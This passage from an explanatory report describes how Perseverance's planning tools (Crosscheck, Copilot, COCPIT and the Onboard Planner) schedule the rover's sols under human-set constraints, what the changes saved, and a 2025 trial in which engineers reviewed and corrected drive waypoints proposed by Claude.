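Yelamanchili and colleagues list three ways to deal with such a conflict. The user can change the constraints on the activity in the way, on something placed before it, or on the activity that failed.

Nothing comes before the panorama here, but the user could change its earliest start to 10:45. Copilot would then put the panorama at 10:45 and the drive at 12:25, leaving room for the reading at 10:00.

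Changing the reading's window is less promising. If the reading may start as late as 11:00, the mast is free, but the wheel heaters are on and the reading fails because of the power limit. Crosscheck now gives step 3 as the first failure step, because the drive is in the way. If the reading may start as late as 12:40, it fits after the drive, but the rover will have moved and may measure the wrong ground. Copilot would accept this plan unless someone had added a constraint requiring the reading to come before the drive.

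Planners can't change some constraints. In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity failed because it conflicted with an orbiter's radio session. The science planners couldn't move the session or change the rule about what could run alongside it, so the practical repair was to change the activity's time window. In another example, an activity was required to run in parallel with one that needed the same equipment, so the likely repair was to change or remove that requirement. If an activity fails because the drill hasn't been stowed, the user may have to add an activity that stows it.

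Energy failures are harder to trace to one activity, since everything that has run so far has used some of the battery. Crosscheck lists the energy users up to a chosen time, with the largest first. In an example from its developers, preheating for driving used about 232 watt-hours and preheating for the arm about 162, together more than 90 percent of the energy on the list. In that case, moving the drive to a warmer hour would help more than cutting a few pictures. But the list could mislead. If the battery was full at 11:00, energy used at 9:00 can't explain a shortage at 13:00, yet the 2020 version still listed it.

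That version left it to people to choose the repair. Its developers hoped to add explicit suggestions for changing constraints later.

### What Copilot has done in practice

The 2020 papers, written before the landing, describe Copilot as a program that schedules the rover's whole day. A month after landing, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) described its daily work as scheduling the rover's wake and sleep periods and its preheating. The descriptions differ because people at first gave Copilot plans in which they had already chosen the times.

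| Period | What people specified | What Copilot did |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2021 | An exact time for each block of activities | Checked the times and added heating, wake and sleep periods |
| From August 25, 2023 | Time windows and required orders, with exact times where needed | Also chose times within the windows |
| From October 5, 2023 | The same, with extra automatic constraints at first | Also prepared the file from which the rover makes its own schedule |

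The same algorithm could do all this because a pinned time is the shortest possible window. If someone pins a panorama to 10:00, Copilot must either schedule it then or reject it. A window from 10:00 to 12:00 lets Copilot choose a time within it, so people leave more of the decision to Copilot when they set wider windows.

Gaines and colleagues confirm that Copilot still used fixed times in April 2022. Crosscheck was already useful because it could show why Copilot had rejected a time a person had chosen. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) gives the date of the change to time windows.

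People handed over the timing gradually. Connell, Reich and colleagues explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (2025) that the ground software at first added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. This took extra development effort, but it let people get used to the new system while its behaviour stayed close to what they knew. The team then worked on lifting these restrictions, and by February 2025 people were giving Copilot more flexibility.

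The software has since taken over some of the corrections that people used to make. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes activities that need heating but have less than 15 minutes of flexibility, so they can miss their window if the equipment warms up more slowly than predicted. For these, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier and forces the rover to wake and begin heating sooner. This uses more energy but makes the observation less likely to fail. By September 25, 2025, the rover had carried out 384 plans under the new arrangement, covering 656 sols.

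### Changing constraints instead of dragging activities

A TAP using MAPGEN could drag the panorama to 10:45 and see the other activities move. A COCPIT user working with time windows changes the panorama's earliest start time, reruns Copilot and looks at the result. COCPIT users can still drag activities along the timeline, and did so routinely when they pinned every block.

The newer method has the advantage of recording what people need in the plan. MAPGEN's reference schedule kept an activity near its previous time without storing the reason. A window from 11:30 to 12:30 stays in the plan when other activities change, and the next person can see it. But the user has to know where Copilot will place an activity within its window. Someone who wants the panorama near noon and gives it a window from 10:00 to 14:00 will probably get 10:00.

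Experienced operators found this strange. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that people might expect a smart choice that reduces heating or time awake, and be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. The mission trained operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity would start as early as they had allowed, even if that wasted energy. The developers also wanted the ground software to save energy by adjusting the timing within the windows people had set.

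Copilot's schedule may be worse than one a good search could produce, but it is easier to predict. It should also be easier to defend than the output of MAPGEN's "plan all" command, because Copilot usually gives each activity the earliest time still available when it reaches that activity. To explain a placement, the user needs to know the order in which Copilot considered the activities, which Crosscheck can show step by step.

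Crosscheck's developers contrast it with MAPGEN, which they say "does not explicitly indicate why the planner could not achieve the desired result". That fairly describes what a TAP saw when an activity failed to fit during a shift, but it is too broad for MAPGEN as a whole, because the Constraint Editor did show users nogoods for the scientists' requests. Crosscheck's main advance was to give people on shift an explanation of the failure that was short enough to use.

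### Did people trust it?

Before the landing, the intended users tested the tools in weekly sessions, building plans in COCPIT and using Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. The developers report, without giving counts, that users could usually tell what to change just from the notes on the failed activities. Users found some of the vocabulary unfamiliar and needed background on how Copilot worked to understand everything on the screen. Nobody had yet used the tools to plan a real sol on Mars.

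The later accounts also come from JPL staff who built the system or helped introduce it, and most of these accounts cover the ground tools and the rover's scheduler together. Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than developing the software. Connell helped lead the engineering of COCPIT and Copilot and worked shifts coordinating the daily plan, and so was well placed to judge.

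More than 150 staff took part in training before the change in 2023. Hazelrig and colleagues found that a seminar was enough to explain simple ideas, but the people leading operations needed time to see the scheduler work for themselves before they fully trusted it. Waldram says that trust came once operators were used to constraints, developers had checked how the software encoded them, and the mission was saving time and energy.

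Some corrections show where the software's rules were too strict or out of date. When users combined activities into a block, COCPIT at first allowed only times that fit every activity's window. The developers chose this rule because they feared the scientists would want a strict guarantee that the software would respect their requests. But the teams found it "draconian" and accepted a looser rule that the developers expected to work 99 percent of the time.

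Another case involved the camera on SuperCam, an instrument on the rover's mast. The mission had recently allowed the camera to run during orbiter radio sessions again, but the automatic constraints still prevented this. Hazelrig and colleagues show that users overrode the restriction by hand for the month or two until the automation was updated.

People also had to deal with disagreements between power forecasts. At landing, the team had not validated Copilot's power model and used a separate program to estimate battery charge. In 2025 the mission still had three unreconciled power models. So when Crosscheck shows that an activity failed because it would run the battery too low, the reason is clear, but the forecast behind it may be too cautious.

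### Did it save time?

In 2021, before Perseverance had started its regular work, NASA said that COCPIT would cut hours from planning. This statement described an aim, as did similar ones about Copilot in the 2020 papers. The mission wanted to plan each cycle in five hours from the day it landed, compared with the roughly seven hours Curiosity's team was taking in 2020.

Waldram reports that Perseverance's planning took 6.5 hours on average by January 2025. Two months later, Hazelrig and colleagues reported that planning a single sol took less than six hours, and that the process had become an hour shorter since the rover's scheduler came into use. The two figures are compatible because plans for several sols take longer. The reduction is probably real, though the mission had not reached its original goal.

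It is much harder to tell how much of the reduction came from Copilot, because these hours also include choosing targets, writing command sequences and checking them, and the team was improving those steps too. COCPIT's design lead writes on a portfolio page, *COCPIT*, that the interface's consistent design saved several hours, but gives no before-and-after figures.

According to the same page, Copilot returns a plan in one or two minutes, so ten runs would take at most 20 minutes of a six-hour shift. A faster scheduler would hardly shorten the day, but avoiding one long discussion about why an activity had failed might save more time than all ten runs take.

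## What do people still decide when software reschedules the rover or plans its drives?

The schedule that Copilot makes on Earth is now only a forecast. Since October 5, 2023, Perseverance's team has sent activities to the rover with time windows and other constraints, and a scheduler on the rover, called the Onboard Planner, has set the actual times. The mission uses the name Simple Planner for the whole system, which also includes COCPIT, Copilot and the other software on the ground.

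MAPGEN's time ranges never left Earth. The TAP had to settle on one timetable before engineers could write the commands.

### Why fixed times wasted part of the sol

Until the change, Perseverance followed a master sequence, as earlier rovers had, waking up, heating its equipment and starting each activity at times that people had fixed on Earth. An activity that ran long could force the rover to cancel the next one. Gaines and colleagues explain that people therefore reserved enough extra time to keep such cancellations to fewer than one plan in 100. As a result, activities in the Curiosity campaigns that JPL studied finished more than 20 percent early on average, and the rover then stayed awake with nothing to do until the next fixed start.

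With Simple Planner, the team sends the rover the constraints from COCPIT, along with each activity's expected duration and the cutoff time at which the rover must stop it. People still write the command sequences that carry out each activity. The onboard scheduler chooses when to start a sequence but cannot change its commands.

Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview*, say the system is "simple" partly because its designers targeted the largest sources of waste rather than seeking the best possible schedule. The designers accepted that some time and energy would still go unused. The onboard scheduler works through activities the same way as Copilot.

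### What sets off a new schedule

Two programs on the rover share the work. One makes schedules. The other, the plan controller, runs about once a second, starts and stops activities, and makes small adjustments without waiting for a new schedule. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describes the adjustments:

- **Pull:** if the rover is idle and a later activity is already allowed to start, the controller starts it early.
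- **Push:** if an activity is not ready at its scheduled time, for example because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it.
- **Veto:** if the delay grows too long, the controller takes the activity out of the current schedule. The scheduler may find it another time within its window.

Larger changes require a new schedule. The scheduler runs when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or the controller vetoes or aborts it. It also runs when an activity ends earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 runs per sol, averaging about 16.

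Each run of the scheduler took six seconds on average in the first year, on a 133-megahertz processor shared with about 90 other tasks. To keep runs short, the scheduler considers only some of the remaining activities at a time. The rest wait in a hopper, as in MAPGEN.

The scheduler may move an activity within its window, drop it, or adjust the rover's naps and heating accordingly. It cannot change the times of radio sessions. Its requests to sleep or wake go through the same checks as commands from Earth, and the fault monitors that protect the rover from human mistakes also protect it from the scheduler's.

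### A sol in which the work finishes early

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team sends these four activities:

| Activity | Expected duration | May start | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock pictures | 60 minutes | 10:00–11:00 | None |
| Drive | 90 minutes | 10:30–12:30 | After the rock pictures, with warm wheels |
| Pictures of the new site | 30 minutes | 11:00–14:30 | After the drive |
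| Dust-devil movie | 20 minutes | 12:00–15:00 | Optional, after the site pictures |

In Copilot's forecast, the rover takes the rock pictures at 10:00, heats its wheels from 10:20 to 11:00, starts the drive at 11:00, takes the site pictures from 12:30 to 13:00, and then sleeps. The forecast shows no energy left for the movie.

On Mars, the rock pictures finish at 10:35, 25 minutes early. This triggers rescheduling, but the wheels are still too cold to drive. The morning is warmer than predicted, so the wheels are ready at 10:45, and the controller moves the drive up to that time. The rover reaches its destination in 60 minutes instead of 90 and starts the site pictures at 11:45.

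When the drive ends early, the scheduler runs again using the battery's actual charge, which is higher than forecast because the rover has spent less time heating and driving. The movie now fits and runs from 12:15 to 12:35. Even with this extra observation, the rover goes to sleep 25 minutes earlier than planned.

With fixed times, the rover would have sat awake from 10:35 to 11:00 and again from 12:00 to 12:30. It would have gone to sleep at 13:00 without making the movie.

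The scheduler can account for a preference only if people have entered it as a constraint. If the scientists preferred noon light for the site pictures, they had to set noon as the earliest start time. The onboard software can also accept a preferred time, but according to Waldram, the mission decided not to enable that feature.

### When an activity runs late or fails

The same flexibility helps when something takes longer than expected. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, part of Perseverance's arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than forecasts or past experience suggested. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, explain that the first arm movement would previously have failed. Instead, the controller waited, and the windows people had set for the rest of the sol were wide enough to absorb the delay,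 which saved both the arm activity and a later drive. Between sols 142 and 777, when times were fixed, late heating had caused failures eight times.

If an activity does fail, the rover needs to know which later ones still make sense. People decide this in advance by choosing what each activity requires of an earlier one. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, describe three conditions:

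| Condition on the earlier activity | When the later activity may run |
|---|---|
| Completed with success | Only if the earlier one succeeded |
| Finished | If the earlier one ran and ended, even in failure |
| Finished or not scheduled | Also if the earlier one never got a place in the schedule |

The condition people set for starting an activity can determine how much of a sol's plan still runs after another activity fails. In one test, an activity could not run because its command sequence had never reached the rover. The next activity did not run either when its condition was that the first had "finished", but it ran when the condition was "finished or not scheduled".

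The loosest condition may be right for pictures of the ground around the rover, since they are useful wherever the rover ends up. Placing an instrument on a particular rock at the new site makes sense only if the drive succeeded. The software cannot distinguish these cases unless someone has thought about what each observation is for.

The largest energy savings also followed failures. On sols 942 and 947, soon after the new system came into use, Perseverance tried to collect a rock sample, but a safety check stopped it both times. The scheduler cancelled the remaining heating and let the rover sleep, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team finished the sampling on the third attempt, in a three-sol plan that also had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that if activities had run at fixed times,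 the team would have needed a sol to recharge before the second attempt and three more planning cycles after it to reach the same point.

### Approving a plan without final times

The approval meeting in 2004 dealt with one timetable, but Perseverance's team can't review every timetable that the constraints allow. If each of ten activities can end early, on time or late, the sol can unfold in 3¹⁰ (59,049) ways, not counting failures.

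According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the original idea was to "simulate the multiverse": the team would simulate many possible sols, deal with the bad outcomes and then approve the plan. Instead, the team now simulates the most likely case, approves the plan and deals with real problems when they occur.

Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the possible sols differ less than one might expect from their number. Most of the cameras work only in daylight. Three instruments share the mast, and three others share the end of the arm. The time windows and activity order that the scientists require rule out many other combinations. The team also doesn't have time to prepare alternative sols, so the rover won't drill a rock on a sol when the team planned a drive.

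The simulation program, SSim, contains parts of the rover's software and starts from the rover's latest data. It makes a schedule, steps through the sol and reschedules along the way. But Connell and colleagues point out that SSim has to rely on predicted temperatures and battery charge, and that differences in how long activities take will trigger rescheduling at different times than on Mars. A successful simulation is therefore good evidence that the plan works if the sol goes roughly as expected, but weaker evidence that it works under an unusual combination of events, such as a cold morning followed by a failed drive.

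In those cases, the team relies more on limits it sets in advance. For example, a drive might have to start by 12:30, after an observation that should end at 11:30. If the observation runs long, it could delay the drive past 12:30. A cutoff at 12:20 makes the rover stop the observation and leaves ten minutes to put the instrument away. COCPIT has an option that protects the most important activities in this way. People also set the lowest charge the battery may reach during the plan and the charge it should have when the next plan takes over.

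Optional activities let the team request more than its power forecast allows. Hazelrig and colleagues jokingly classify this as a "lie". The forecast made on the ground is too cautious, so the team leaves optional activities out of it and relies on the rover to run them only if there is enough energy. In 2004, the TAP had to cut the excess requests before the plan went to Mars. With optional activities, those cuts can wait until the rover checks its charge.

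Very little had to be cut. Chien describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 percent of the optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 percent to the other activities. This high rate suggests that the forecast had excluded a lot of work the rover could have done. One optional activity, a dust-devil movie, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing dust devils.

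The team now approves the activities and their commands, the permitted times and orderings, the battery limits, and one simulated version of the sol. Someone must judge whether every start between 10:30 and 12:30 would be acceptable for the drive, rather than approve a single start time of 10:45. Checking a window can be harder. For an observation, it means making sure that nothing in the window would spoil the result, instead of just knowing the light and temperature at one time.

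The next shift also needs to know what the rover did and when. The rover may have followed a quite different timetable from the one people saw before sending the plan, so a program uses the returned data to make a copy of the plan with the actual times. The team reviews this copy and uses it to start the next simulation.

### How the mission introduced it

The mission team had hoped to start using Simple Planner 90 days after landing, but it took more than two and a half years. The delay made testing easier because, as Reich and Chien explain, the testers could rerun real plans from about 500 sols on Mars with the onboard scheduler in control. The testers dropped a programme of randomised tests that Reich and Chien say would have been critical at landing.

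Tests on Perseverance began in spring 2023. In the first, the scheduler had control for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio sessions, heating and sleep. The third covered a whole sol of real science and engineering. In August, the team held a full rehearsal with the rover's twin on Earth. They had to do the planning for it on days when they were not planning for the real rover.

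Moffi and colleagues report that science teams had a different worry from the engineers: that people would investigate how a "shiny & new" system behaved instead of doing science. From February to May 2023, the developers met the instrument teams every week to go over the coming changes. They promised that the software would only adjust times, and that people would still control what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

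Training took more than ten hours over seven sessions and covered planning and what to do when something went wrong. For about the first six months, each shift had a specialist who understood the scheduler and could explain its behaviour to the others. The specialists then handed their duties to engineers in existing roles.

By May 2024, the scheduler no longer had to keep every activity in its original order, and it could also run optional activities.

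The team had agreed beforehand when it would return to fixed times. A ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day, but the team would reconsider if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. Any strange behaviour in the heating would probably have made the team go back, but that never happened. According to Chien, the onboard scheduler had run 10,688 times by September 25, 2025, and had started 11,864 of the activities people requested. The team had gone back to fixed times only for special situations such as a software update or solar conjunction, when the Sun blocks communication with Mars.

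### What the rover gained

In the first year, Simple Planner saved about 10 percent of the energy that Perseverance's generator produced, mainly because the rover spent less time awake with nothing to do and less energy on heating. But Verma and colleagues found that about half of the saved energy went to waste because the battery was often too full to store it. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for driving over the same period.

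Much of the waste came from cautious planning on Earth. People stopped adding activities when a forecast showed the battery reaching its limit, even though the real battery never came within 12 percentage points of that limit all year. Of the team's 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90 percent full. The onboard scheduler can recover time and energy from a plan, but it can't create new activities to use them.

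Earlier starts and later cutoffs added nearly 800 metres of driving by September 2024, and as much as 75 metres on a single drive. These figures are better supported than NASA's estimate of what MAPGEN added, because the team could compare actual start times with those forecast for the same sol. They are still estimates by the people who run the system. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably reconstruct where the rover would have gone over many sols under the old method, since each plan depends on the one before.

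### What went wrong, and what people restricted

From the rollout to January 2025, the mission filed 159 incident reports, 25 of them related to Simple Planner. Six of the 25 concerned activities that failed. Far more of the problems came to light on the ground than on Mars. Gaines counts five reports in the first year that involved flaws in the onboard software, and two in which the mission lost an activity. In one, an activity failed to get a place in the schedule. In the other, the software rejected a plan file that had arrived by an unusual route.

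Heating caused a large share of the trouble. The scheduler needs tables of how long each part takes to warm up at different times of day. People still have to check these tables by hand because the program that prepares them makes mistakes.

Some hardware also leaves the scheduler less freedom. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on and off puts extra load on the arm, so people force the rover to stay awake through several activities when the scheduler would otherwise let it sleep. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the main arm, has a narrow range of safe temperatures, and its heating can't vary much. More accurate heating still improved its measurements, because fixed schedules had often left it too warm.

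The mission left several other features switched off, including one that would have let the rover choose between a shorter and a longer version of an activity. According to Waldram, they were not useful enough to justify the testing and development they needed. The decision seems to have had more to do with this effort than with distrust, since the team was removing restrictions on ordering over the same period.

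Hazelrig and colleagues write that experienced operators are familiar with command mistakes and know how to correct them, but can take much longer to understand a failure that results from the scheduler's choices. They describe a "sense of helplessness" that people tolerate only because the benefits are large. The saved samples and longer drives therefore mattered for acceptance as well as for science. Knowing that the old method was still available presumably also helped operators accept the scheduler.

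### Drives planned with generative AI

The onboard scheduler can start a drive early or give it more time, but it does not choose the route. Human rover drivers normally do that by studying images and marking waypoints, places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between them, Perseverance's AutoNav software can steer around obstacles by itself.

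In December 2025, JPL tried having a generative AI model choose the waypoints. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that the trial used Anthropic's Claude, a model that can analyse images. Claude used high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10.

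According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave the model information they had gathered over years of driving the rover. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed the result and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the mission's format.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its projected positions. They also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments.

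JPL and Anthropic don't quite agree on what the model had to work with. JPL says it used the same imagery as human planners, while Anthropic says it had not seen the pictures taken from the ground. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it explains why the drivers needed to make the change. It also means JPL's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" fits the model's draft better than the route the rover followed.

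According to Anthropic, which makes the model, the engineers expect this method to halve the time needed to plan a route. That forecast is based on two drives, and Anthropic gives no figures for how long either method took. The drives show that the model could produce a usable route that needed few corrections, but not how often it would miss a hazard. AutoNav was also there to steer around obstacles that the waypoints did not allow for.

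Choosing a route is also a different task from planning a sol. A route depends mostly on the ground, including whether a slope is too steep or the wheels might sink into the sand. An activity plan has to fit the drive in with everything else that people want to do with the same hours and battery. The December 10 drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. If the scientists had wanted an hour of that time to study a rock beside the rover, it could have driven only about 148 metres at the same speed. Even if the model's route was safe for all 246 metres, the team would still have had to decide whether studying the rock was worth driving about 98 metres less.
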